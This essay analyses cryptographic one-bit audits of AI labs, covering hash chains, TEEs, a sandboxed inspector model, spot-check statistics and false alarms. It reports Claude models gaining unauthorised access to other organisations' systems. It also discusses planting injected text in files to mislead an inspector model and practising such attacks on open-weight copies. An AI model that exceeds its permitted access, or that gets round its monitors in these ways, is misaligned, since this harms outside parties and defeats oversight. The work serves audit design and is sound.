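A company that can see an inspector's questions can change what the inspector finds. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which regulators can search for fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that came up. This made the problem look under control to anyone running those searches, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

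Cryptographers prevent this kind of tidying-up with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lab runs its data and a random number through a public function and gives the auditor the short result before learning the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard requirements. The result must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning the lab can't feasibly produce different data later that match it. The random number is needed because a plain hash is binding but doesn't hide data that are easy to guess. An auditor who knew everything in a configuration file except one setting with 64 plausible values could hash all 64 versions and see which one matched.

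Rowstron uses plain hashes, but the list of them goes to the box and not to the auditor. The design first fixes the codebase and then everything the inspector model reads:

1. The lab sends the box its signed list of file hashes, called the file map, and a signed hash of the whole map. The box checks that the two agree.
2. The box and the lab each hash the map's hash together with the session ticket. The result is the first link of the transcript hash chain.
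3. After every request from the inspector model and every reply from the lab, both sides hash the previous link together with the request and the reply. They exchange signatures on the links, so any disagreement shows.
4. When the reply is a file, the box also checks it against the map.
5. When the model reaches a verdict, the lab signs the verdict together with the latest link. The box adds the question, signs the result and sends it to the auditor.

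Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so if the lab later altered the third of 50 replies in its records, every link from the third onwards would change, and the last would no longer match the one the lab had signed.

Rowstron checked the design with two formal verification tools. The first modeled a malicious lab that could present clean and doctored versions of the same file at the same time. Even then, the auditor never accepted a result unless the chain contained everything the inspector model had read, including any planted text. The second confirmed that a lab can't disown a transcript it has signed. Both proofs are about the record, so they don't show that the verdict is correct.

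A perfect record also doesn't show that the files are the ones the lab uses. A lab could copy its training code, delete the incriminating lines and hash the copy, and every check in the chain would succeed. It could also leave files out of the map. Because the search tool runs on the lab's machine, the lab could even try to hide a listed file from the inspector model by leaving it out of the search results. The box stops the audit if the model opens a file that an earlier search should have returned, but the model may never open it. Having the box fetch every file in the map and do its own searching would be safer, but it would bring more of the lab's data into the box.

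A commitment also loses much of its value if the lab knows the test before it commits. Luck and colleagues showed this for schemes in which a company proves, without revealing its model, that the model passes an audit. By designing training data around a known test, they produced a model that scored over 99 per cent on the test and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography still worked, since the proof used the model the company had committed to. Six of the nine earlier schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They propose using test data that are independent of the model and of everything used to train it.

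The weekly question about the chain of thought has the same weakness, because the lab knows the question all year and can prepare a clean copy before committing. Drawing the question from a bank of 20 after the lab has committed helps only if preparing for all 20 is much harder than preparing for one.

Godinot and colleagues hide the real test inside a larger one. In their example, an audit checks whether a model treats two groups of people equally. If the test has 400 cases split evenly between the groups, a company can hide a one-percentage-point gap by changing two answers. Under their protocol, the company must answer a much larger set of cases, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique to read some of the answers without the company learning which. The company then has to falsify many more answers to be fairly sure of passing.

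The more answers the company falsifies, the more likely the auditor is to catch it. If the company changes m of n answers, and the auditor already knows the right answers to k cases that the company can't recognise, the chance of catching at least one change is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. With two of 400 answers changed and ten known cases, the chance is about 5 per cent. With 40 changed, it is about 65 per cent. The same formula gives a good estimate for any random spot check, including a check on whether the box's files are the ones in use.

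### Whether the box reads what the lab runs

*Attestable Audits* describes a way to check that the model serving users is the one that was audited. The audit result goes into a public log with the model's hash. When the company later loads a model into a TEE to answer users, the TEE compares that model's hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. The equivalent for training would be a server that starts a run only if the hash of the run's reward code appears in that week's file map. But the lab could bypass an ordinary server, and current TEEs are poorly suited to training the largest models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the US research institute MIRI, proposes gathering evidence with network taps instead.

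An answer based on complete and genuine files can still mislead if the files come from the wrong part of the company. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in three areas: operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a weekly box had read only the reward code for programming tasks, it could have correctly reported "no" for those files throughout the training of all three models.

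Anthropic also reported that filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of its supervised training examples. This filtering involved no reward code, so a box that read only reward code would have missed it too. The auditor and the lab would have to decide beforehand whether such filtering counts as a violation.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research guesses that many teams built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Redwood had no inside knowledge of the cause. It argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the error. The spot-check formula supports this. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, 100 of them will include at least one faulty sample more than 99.9 per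 cent of the time. But a separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, so the same check would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

*Auditor in a box* describes the gap by distinguishing positive from negative commitments, using "commitment" more loosely than cryptographers do. A positive commitment proves that the lab is doing what it claims, and a negative commitment, or completeness statement, proves that it is doing nothing else. For the weekly question, the positive part is that certain reward functions are in use and ignore the chain of thought, and the negative part is that there are no other reward functions. A working pipeline provides only the positive part. Hashes can't provide the negative part, because they show that a file hasn't changed but can't show that no other file exists.

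The post therefore relies on the visiting evaluator, who can use access to the lab's data and part of its codebase to look for training that the pipeline doesn't cover. As a precedent, it mentions that METR placed a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, inside Anthropic. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic third-party assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI.

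The post's claim that such a visit supplies the negative commitment is too strong. The lab decides what the evaluator can see, and part of a codebase doesn't show everything the company is doing. The evaluator can only report what a search found, and that report is more convincing if the search draws on records that are hard to falsify together, such as the cluster's job history, cloud bills and conversations with several teams.

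The result also goes out of date. If engineers move the reward code to a new repository and nobody reconnects the box, the box will keep reading the old repository and reporting "no", even though nobody has lied. This is why the post calls for the evaluator to return periodically.

If the lab knows the date of the visit, it can reconnect the box the day before. Weekly commitments make reconnecting it much less useful. If the auditor keeps each week's commitment, the evaluator can choose past weeks at random, have the lab open those commitments, and compare the files with the code that the job history lists as having run. Suppose the lab has done 400 training runs since the last visit and the evaluator traces 20 of them. If 40 runs bypassed the box, the evaluator has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only two did, the chance is about 10 per cent. A visit is therefore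 likely to reveal a disconnected pipeline but will probably miss a single hidden run.

The evaluator could also test the connection directly by having a small throwaway model trained on its own chain of thought, without telling the lab's training teams which week this will happen. If the box still reports "no", the wiring or the inspector model is faulty. The auditor loses that week's real answer, because they can't infer anything about the other runs from a "yes" that week.

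### Text that misleads the inspector model

The inspector model receives both its instructions and the lab's files as text, so a lab can plant passages in its files that push the model towards a clean verdict. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which planted text misled all 13 frontier models tested, with success rates between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts.

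Even if attempts to mislead the inspector model rarely succeed, the lab can practise. If the plan names an open-weight model so that both sides can examine it, the lab can run a copy on its own machines and keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Rowstron accepts that the inspector model may be misled into passing a lab that should have failed, since it must read the lab's files to do its job. Rowstron suggests that the auditor also ask the model whether the files contain such an attempt, but the same text may mislead it again.

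*Auditor in a box* proposes that the plan approve several models and pick one at random for each run. The post argues that planted text would then have to work on all of them. That holds if the text must be certain to succeed every week, but text that works on four of five models still has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in any one week. Repeated runs help the auditor, because such text has only about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding ten weeks in a row. However, the lab can test planted text on all five models, and Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families. Running all five models every week and releasing "yes" if any of them reports a violation would be stricter than picking one. The output would still be one bit, but there would be more false alarms.

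The post also proposes that each side put its own detector in front of the inspector model, without showing it to the other side. The lab can't practise against a detector it has never seen, so it can only test a deception in real audits, where a failed attempt may expose it. To keep the cap at one bit, an alarm would have to produce "yes", so the auditor couldn't tell an attempted deception from a violation.

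This should work well against planted text, but it requires the lab to let code it hasn't reviewed read its files. Under the post's proposal, the detector would have read-only access and a tiny output, but a hostile detector could still use its alarm to reveal a valuable secret. As a compromise, the auditor could commit to the detector's code at the start of the year and disclose it at the end, when a new detector replaces it. The lab could then run the old detector on its stored files and check whether planted text had triggered its alarms. That would discourage abuse by the auditor, although it couldn't take back a leaked bit.

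Ordinary code can answer some questions without a language model. Redwood Research describes a test of whether the chain of thought affects the reward. The code picks a random training episode, changes only the chain of thought, and checks whether the reward changes. If the reward varies by chance, the test looks for differences larger than the usual variation. Inside the box, a program could do this for thousands of episodes and release "yes" if it found a clear difference. The program only compares two numbers, so planted text can't sway its answer. The lab could still supply a fake reward function or leave out some episodes, so the test doesn't replace the evaluator's visits. It also wouldn't detect filters that select training examples. But where such a test exists, it is better than asking a model to read the code and give an opinion.

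### When later exposure deters

Rowstron's main answer to planted text is that it leaves a record. The text must be in the files before the audit starts, and once the inspector model reads it, the hash chain includes it. The lab must then sign the chain to get its clean result, so it can't cheat this way without signing evidence of it. Rowstron considers the risk of a false pass acceptable where a suspicious auditor can turn to the courts or a contract. *Auditor in a box* also assumes that neither side wants to be caught, and mentions suing a lab that plants such text.

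Whether this deters a lab depends on the chance of exposure as well as the penalty. If cheating is worth $50 million to a lab and exposure would cost it $500 million, a lab that cares only about money will cheat unless the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. The chance may well be lower, because under Rowstron's design the lab keeps the full record of its exchanges with the box, which Rowstron calls the evidence locker, and holds the only key to the encrypted log. For cheating to be exposed, someone must have a reason to demand the record, the lab must produce it, and a reader must recognise the planted text. If the chances of these three steps are 20, 50 and 60 per cent, the chance of exposure is 6 per cent, which is too low to deter the lab.

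The demand for the record is the weakest point, because an auditor who sees only clean answers has no reason to be suspicious. The plan should therefore require some records to be opened at random. An evaluator could read them on the lab's premises, so that no files leave. Suppose the evaluator opens four weeks' records a year, chosen after the lab has signed the records for every week. If the lab cheated in 13 weeks, the evaluator has about a 70 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. If it cheated in only one week, the chance is about 8 per cent.

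The lab can't substitute a cleaned-up record, because the substitute wouldn't match the signatures the auditor holds. But the lab can claim to have lost the real one, so the contract should treat a missing record as a failed audit. It should also specify what happens if the evaluator finds planted text, since the signatures prove that the text was in the files but not who put it there. A lab could blame a contractor, or a coding model that wrote an odd comment. If the contract makes the lab responsible for everything in its files, the auditor doesn't have to prove intent.

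Next year's inspector model may recognise planted text that misleads this year's, and the plan could let the newer model reread old transcripts inside the box. A lab thinking of planting text would then have to fool models that it can't yet practise on. Each new answer would count towards the lab's total of released bits.

Late exposure deters much less if the lab expects to gain a decisive lead first or doubts that anyone will enforce the penalty. It also can't prevent accidents like Anthropic's, where nobody was trying to cheat. For the chain of thought, though, finding out a few months late would still be useful, because evaluators could stop treating that model's reasoning as reliable evidence and check whether later models had learned from its transcripts.

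## How much evidence one bit can carry

Even if the files are genuine and nobody has planted text in them, the auditor receives only a yes or a no, but that answer can summarize a large number of tests. Suppose a lab runs a million training episodes in a week, and the box applies Redwood Research's test to 300 of them, changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. Releasing every result would give the auditor 300 bits, almost six years' worth at one bit a week. The box can instead release "yes" if any episode failed and "no" if all passed, which limits the output to one bit whether it tests 300 episodes or 300,000.

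After a "no", the auditor knows that every check passed, but after a "yes", the auditor knows only that at least one of the 300 episodes failed, not which ones or how many. This suits an auditor who expects "no" in most weeks and will visit the lab after a "yes".

### The rule of three

A "no" is also evidence about the episodes the box didn't test. Let p be the share of the week's episodes in which the chain of thought affected the reward, and n the number of episodes the box tests.

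1. A randomly chosen episode passes with probability 1 − p.
2. All n episodes pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. This probability is 5 per cent when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. If p were any larger, a "no" would come up less than 5 per cent of the time.
4. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If n random checks all pass, the auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

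With 300 clean checks, the limit is 1 per cent, so up to 10,000 episodes could still be bad in a week with a million. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03 per cent, or up to 300 bad episodes in the same week. The total number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 clean checks give the same percentage for a billion episodes as for a million.

The 95 per cent is how often the method works. If exactly 1 per cent of episodes were bad every week, 300 checks would find none of them in about one week in 20. For 99 per cent confidence, an auditor can replace the 3 with 4.6, which means about 460 checks for the same 1 per cent limit.

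Finding very rare violations takes far more checks. At least 30,000 random checks would have been needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the error in training Claude Opus 4.6 that exposed fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. Results from clean weeks can be combined. If the box makes 300 checks a week for a year and all 15,600 are clean, the average violation rate over the year is below about 0.02 per cent. The rate in a single week could still have been almost 1 per cent.

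The box doesn't need to sample if each check is fast. For example, a program that compares two lists can go through every item. Checks by a language model take longer. In Rowstron's experiment, each yes-or-no answer took roughly one to two minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 checks would take a single inspector model almost the whole week.

The rule assumes that the box samples at random from a complete list. The lab therefore has to commit to the week's files before the draw, and the sample can't include episodes that the lab left off the list.

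### When the test misses violations

The rule also assumes that the test recognises every violation in the sample. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

If the test catches only half of the violations it examines, a random episode fails it with probability p/2. So n clean checks show that p/2 is below 3/n, which puts p below 6/n. The limit becomes 2 per cent for 300 checks and 0.06 per cent for 10,000. For a test that catches a share s of violations, the limit is 3/(s × n), so the auditor can make up for a weak test by running more checks.

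That works only if the misses are random. Suppose an inspector model recognises reward code that reads the chain of thought directly, but overlooks code that gets it through a helper function in another file. Each kind might account for half of the violations across the industry, while every violation in one lab is of the second kind. Ten thousand clean checks would then show nothing about that lab. A lab could also find such a gap on purpose by testing code against a copy of the inspector model.

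*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) suggests that one half was a realistic figure for language models reading code at the start of 2026. It tested 22 models on 92 real cases in which a scientific paper didn't match its code, and the two best models found 46.7 per cent. Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out, since nothing in the paper pointed to it. An auditor looking for practices that a lab hasn't disclosed has much the same problem. A lab's private code would also be long and unfamiliar. The models did worse on longer inputs, and most did worst on the newest papers, which they were unlikely to have seen in training.

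Newer systems find more. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working alone, caught 58.7 per cent of the same 92 cases. The paper's own system caught 80.4 per cent, using some agents that start from the paper's claims and look for the matching code, and others that start from the code and look for the matching text. If an inspector model did as well on training code, 300 clean checks would give a limit of about 1.25 per cent. But other researchers had already noticed these mismatches, which people often make by accident. Neither paper shows how well a model would find a violation that a lab had deliberately hidden.

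### What an alarm means

Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider misses more serious than false alarms, because a human reviewer can discard the mistaken reports. With a one-bit output, the findings stay in the box, so the auditor can't do this and has to judge an alarm by how often the box is right.

Suppose violations occur in 1 per cent of weeks. The box detects 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of compliant weeks. The table shows what to expect in 10,000 weeks.

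| | Box releases "yes" | Box releases "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant weeks | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All weeks | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 alarms, 90 are real, so about 48 per cent of alarms are correct. A "no" is wrong in 10 cases out of 9,811, or about 0.1 per cent. A lab that never breaks the rule will trigger a false alarm about once every 100 weeks. An alarm is therefore a good reason to send an evaluator but a poor reason to impose a fine.

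In most weeks, the auditor expects a "no" and receives one. By Shannon's measure, the weekly bit in this example carries an average of only about 0.05 bits of information about whether there was a violation. The cap limits how much information the lab can give away, and the auditor will usually learn much less than the cap allows.

When violations are rare, the chance that an alarm is real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical tests, gives the extreme example of a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is real. If it gives one in 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9 per cent of positive results are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 90 per cent reduces that figure only to 4.5 per cent.

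In the weekly audit, too, cutting false alarms raises the reliability of an alarm far more than improving detection does. If the box detected every violation but raised false alarms in 1 per cent of compliant weeks, an alarm would be right about 50 per cent of the time instead of 48. If it detected 90 per cent of violations but raised false alarms in only 0.1 per cent of compliant weeks, an alarm would be right 90 per cent of the time.

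How strongly an auditor should believe an alarm also depends on how much they trusted the lab beforehand. With the original error rates, an auditor who thinks violations occur in 10 per cent of weeks should be 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real, while one who thinks they occur in 0.1 per cent of weeks should be only 8 per cent sure.

Crashes make alarms harder to interpret if the filter turns every crash into a "yes". If the program crashes about once a year for innocent reasons, the chance that an alarm means a violation falls from 48 to about 24 per cent. The lab and the auditor both benefit from a reliable program, so it is worth testing on old files for a few months before anyone relies on its answers.

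Combining many checks also makes false alarms more likely. If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent episodes, a box that runs 300 checks and reports any failure will raise an alarm in 95 per cent of compliant weeks. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of weeks, each check may wrongly flag only about one innocent episode in 30,000. A comparison of two numbers might achieve that, but a language model's assessment of a piece of code probably won't. About 6 per cent of the mismatches reported by Liu and colleagues' finished system were wrong, as were about a quarter of those reported by a simpler version that also had agents searching in both directions.

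The plan could add a second test that examines each flagged episode. If the second test also wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent episodes, and the two tests err independently, the share of weeks with a false alarm falls from 95 per cent to about 3 per cent. The gain is smaller if the same odd-looking but harmless code confuses both tests. The second test will also dismiss some real violations.

Alternatively, the box could release "yes" only if at least eight of the 300 checks fail. That brings false alarms back to about 1 per cent of weeks but makes the box less sensitive. Even if the test catches every violation, the box has a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm only once about 3 per cent of episodes contain one.

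Some false alarms are not caused by the inspector model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on checking computations between rivals, points out that a mismatch could result from cheating or from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and that the mismatch alone doesn't show which. *Auditor in a box* would still make the inspector model more sensitive and accept more false alarms, because its design lets the lab appeal. Without an appeal, the lab and the auditor have to investigate each false alarm. A lab that answers ten separate questions a week, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, can expect about five false alarms a year.

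### Rowstron's 21 codebases

Rowstron tested yes-or-no auditing on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor's model had each paper but not its code, and used the inspector model's one-word answers to reach a verdict on each of five broad questions.

Each codebase took about 20 to 85 minutes to audit, during which the inspector model made 204 to 1,046 requests for files and searches. As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits after giving the auditor's model the wrong paper, chosen at random from the other 20.

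| Question | Verdicts with the right paper | Verdicts that changed with the wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 20, all to "no" |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 19, all to "no" |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 |
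| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 |

With the wrong paper, every answer to the first two questions was correctly "no", so the system doesn't simply approve whatever it reads. But a paper about a different system is an easy mismatch to spot, and 21 correct rejections are a small sample. By the exact version of the rule of three, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13 per cent. A harder control would use the right paper and remove one important component from the code.

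With the right paper, five answers to the first two questions were not a plain "yes". Rowstron looked into these and thought the system was right. For example, one paper described changes to the Linux kernel that were missing from the repository. For another, the system couldn't find the experiment scripts, but the paper mentioned a separate branch of the repository for reproducing its results. That "no" was probably correct for the files the system had read but misleading about the project, and an auditor who received only the bit couldn't have known this.

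The other three questions don't depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20 per cent, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. If a weekly audit used such a question, the answer could switch from "no" to "yes" without any change in the lab's code, and the auditor might mistake this for a change in the lab's behaviour.

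Answers to the cryptography question were the least stable, although it sounds more objective than the question about production quality. One reason may be that some of the codebases contain no cryptography worth checking. For those, the system could reasonably answer "yes", because nothing was wrong, or "not applicable", and it sometimes answered "no". A plan for a one-bit audit should specify in advance the answer for such cases.

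Rowstron had Google's coding tool Gemini CLI answer the same questions with full access to the code and compare its answers with the system's, rather than checking every verdict by hand. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 verdicts, none of them on the first two questions. The check is limited because Gemini CLI ran on the same model as the system under test and had access to its verdicts. Some of the disagreements were about the reasons rather than the answer. In one audit, both answered "yes" to the question about completeness and testing, but the system had mistaken a project written mainly in C++ for a Python project and missed its C++ tests. A one-bit output would hide such a mistake, because the auditor would see only the correct answer.

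Because Rowstron emulated the TEE and ran the model remotely, the experiment tested only the questioning. The code was public, so the model may have seen some of it in training, and nobody had tried to deceive the model.

The inspector model answered between 23 and 54 questions per codebase, each with one of four words, so 54 answers could carry up to 108 bits. To reduce this to one bit, the model that chooses the questions would also have to run inside the box, and only its final verdict could leave. The two models could still exchange the same messages, so the verdict should be no worse, but Rowstron didn't test this arrangement.

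### Which questions suit one bit

A question suits a one-bit output if a clear rule decides whether each item is a violation, a compliant lab should have no violations at all, and the auditor knows what to do after a "yes". Three questions about an AI lab that meet these conditions are:

- **Did the chain of thought affect the reward in any of the sampled training episodes?** Redwood Research's test answers this without a language model's opinion.
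- **Did any training data come from users who had opted out?** *Auditor in a box* suggests a similar question about personal data. The box can compare every user's identifier with the opt-out list and doesn't have to sample. It would miss data from which someone had removed the identifiers.
- **Did any AI agent inside the lab run without the monitoring that the lab had promised?** The box can match the list of jobs on the lab's computers against the monitoring records. The answer is only as good as the list of jobs.

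Sampling suits the first question because a fault in the reward code would probably affect many episodes. It would not suit a search for one forbidden training run among 10,000 jobs. A random sample of 300 jobs would have only a 3 per cent chance of including that run, so the box would have to check every job.

A one-bit answer is poorly suited to questions of degree. There is no clear rule for deciding whether a lab's safety testing is adequate, and two competent reviewers might disagree about the same files. The lab and the auditor can sometimes replace such a question with a precise one, such as whether the lab ran every test on an agreed list before it released a model. A "yes" would then mean only that the lab had followed the list, which might itself be poor.

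The question "Did anything worrying happen this week?" is also unsuitable, because the auditor can't tell what the inspector model looked for. A "no" might mean that nothing worrying happened, or that the model failed to recognise something that did. Questions about causes and amounts, such as which run broke the rule and how many episodes it affected, need more than one bit.

The box lacks the information to answer some questions. *Auditor in a box* gives the example of how a lab's scheduling software divides computing power among jobs, which may depend on context that isn't in the files. A larger output or a more capable model wouldn't help. The lab would have to give the box more to read, or let an evaluator talk to the engineers who run the system.

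## What needs a wider channel

An auditor who wants more than a yes or no has to ask the lab for a larger output alphabet, and the lab has to decide whether the extra detail is worth the extra leakage. The table compares five possible outputs.

| Output | Possible values | Cap in bits | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | Decide whether to send an evaluator |
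| "True", "false", "unsure" or "error" | 4 | 2 | Tell a bad result from a check that broke down |
| Whole-number percentage | 101 | 6.7 | See how close the lab is to a limit and follow the trend |
| Benchmark score to 0.1 of a percentage point | 1,001 | 10 | Compare models with similar scores |
| Report of 3,000 characters, 8 bits each | 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 24,000 | Read what went wrong, where, and why it matters |

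The first four outputs carry ten bits or fewer, but the report's cap is 2,400 times the benchmark score's. A weekly score adds up to 520 bits a year, while a single report could hold 93 random 256-bit keys or a whole code file of 2,000 characters. An honest report in English carries far less information than the cap allows, but a manipulated inspector model doesn't have to write one.

### A benchmark score

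The protocol in *Attestable Audits* produces the kind of score in the fourth row. The auditor's code runs against the lab's model in a sandbox inside the TEE and outputs one aggregated result. The TEE signs an attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the test questions. A single score printed to 300 decimal places could carry about 1,000 bits, so a lab worried about leaking its weights would also have to fix the number of digits.

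The prototype tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit into the protected memory. It answered 51.4 per cent of 500 questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent on an ordinary GPU. The compressed model scored 52.6 and 48.6 per cent on two machines without the protection. The paper attributes the differences between the compressed model's three scores to random choices in generating the text.

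The auditor therefore learns very little from the decimal place. With 500 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way. Rounding to a whole number would lose almost nothing and lower the cap from about 9 bits (500 questions allow 501 scores) to 6.7. Rounding to the nearest five points would leave 21 values, or 4.4 bits, and might still be good enough for a yearly comparison.

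Protection was expensive in this prototype, which ran on ordinary processors. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 inside the TEE, $2.61 on similar processors without it, and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the unprotected processors with the GPU. According to the paper, the overhead should fall to about five times with GPUs that support confidential computing.

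A second test found that the compressed model gave toxic replies 2.4 per cent of the time. If that is 12 replies out of 500, the auditor still can't tell which 12, or whether they were mildly rude or dangerous. A list of up to 12 failed questions would need about 79 bits, almost as much as a 40-question session in Rowstron's design. Recording a pass or fail for each of the 500 questions would need 500 bits.

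### Where the fault is and how serious it is

Locating a fault or describing its severity takes more than one bit, but a few more are enough if the two sides have agreed on the categories. If the box reads 1,000 files, it can release either "no" or the number of one faulty file. These 1,001 possible outputs fit in ten bits.

Reporting severity can take even fewer bits. Of Anthropic's two chain-of-thought errors, one affected about 8 per cent of episodes and the other fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples. A one-bit audit would have released "yes" for both. An audit with five possible answers, such as "none", "below 0.1 per cent", "0.1 to 1 per cent", "1 to 10 per cent" and "above 10 per cent", would have distinguished them using 2.3 bits a week. But a percentage measures only how common a fault is. A rare fault that rewards a model for hiding its intentions could matter more than a common one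 that rewards tidy formatting, and someone would probably have to read the episodes to learn what the fault rewarded.

The lab needs to know where the fault is more than the auditor does, because its engineers have to repair it. The box can give the lab a full report and send the auditor only the bit. This leaks none of the lab's secrets, since the lab already has the files. The full report does create a risk for the auditor, because it would show the lab which passages the inspector model flagged as suspicious, and a dishonest lab could use it to practise hiding them.

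### Problems nobody asked about

Some failures go unreported because nobody wrote a question about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The filters had been off for eleven months. A box that answered only a question about the chain of thought could have truthfully released "no" every week. But if the auditor had asked whether the filters were on for every chat, and the box had access to the right records, one bit could have revealed the problem in the first week.

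People who read widely can notice such things before they know what to ask. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the same risk report for METR, using Anthropic's internal version. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, so a one-bit answer about whether METR agreed would have been "yes". That answer would have left out that they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards. It would also have left out that examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

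The reviewers worked only from the internal report, with no special access to Anthropic's systems, so a written document was enough to change their view. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, so the public learned what the reviewers thought of the monitoring, though it did not see the examples. The channel from the lab to the evaluator is wide, and the one from the evaluator to everyone else is narrower. How well this works depends on the evaluator's judgement and independence.

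METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on far more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A single yes or no about the risk would have left that out. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR also had the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text, which is a very small output about material the reader can't see.

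Preparing material for an outsider can also lead a lab to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic identified a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A weekly bit reporting whether any such incident had occurred would have been "yes" in either case.

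Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A box could run such a search and release one bit at the end, but someone first had to realise that the original search was too narrow.

### Fixed tests and people who follow leads

These cases differ from a weekly pipeline partly in method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed tests with human inspectors. Whoever writes a fixed test must specify the whole analysis beforehand, which takes considerable foresight. A human inspector can use one result to design the next test. To do this, the inspector has to see intermediate results, which may reveal secrets.

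Baker and colleagues describe a range of options for how much the inspector receives, from a single yes or no about compliance to an unlimited flow of intermediate results. Between these, the inspector could receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which parts of the declared material deserve closer scrutiny. They also mention physically isolating inspectors who volunteer for it, so that those inspectors can't pass on the details they have seen.

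An AI agent inside the box could follow leads in much the same way. Its memory, unlike a person's, can be wiped afterwards, so the intermediate results never have to leave the box. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this. Agents have since become much better at finding mismatches between papers and code, though auditing a lab that is trying to deceive them is harder.

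If the agent can answer only "yes" or "no", it can't report anything outside the question, however capable it is. The plan could add a third value, "other", meaning that the agent has found something an evaluator should see. This would raise the cap to about 1.6 bits a week. An "other" would be a good reason for a visit, but its absence would be only weak evidence that there was nothing else to report, since the auditor can't know what the agent would have recognised.

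OpenAI has used people to find problems and automated tests to keep checking for them. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), outside testers with a broad brief found that the image generator DALL-E 3 had gaps in its handling of self-harm imagery and images prone to spreading misinformation. OpenAI then used the testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests in selected areas. With GPT-4, testers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, and their findings helped guide some later measurements. The weekly bit suits repeated checks, but finding new problems requires someone with wide access, which is another reason for the evaluator's return visits.

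### Appeals and the public ledger

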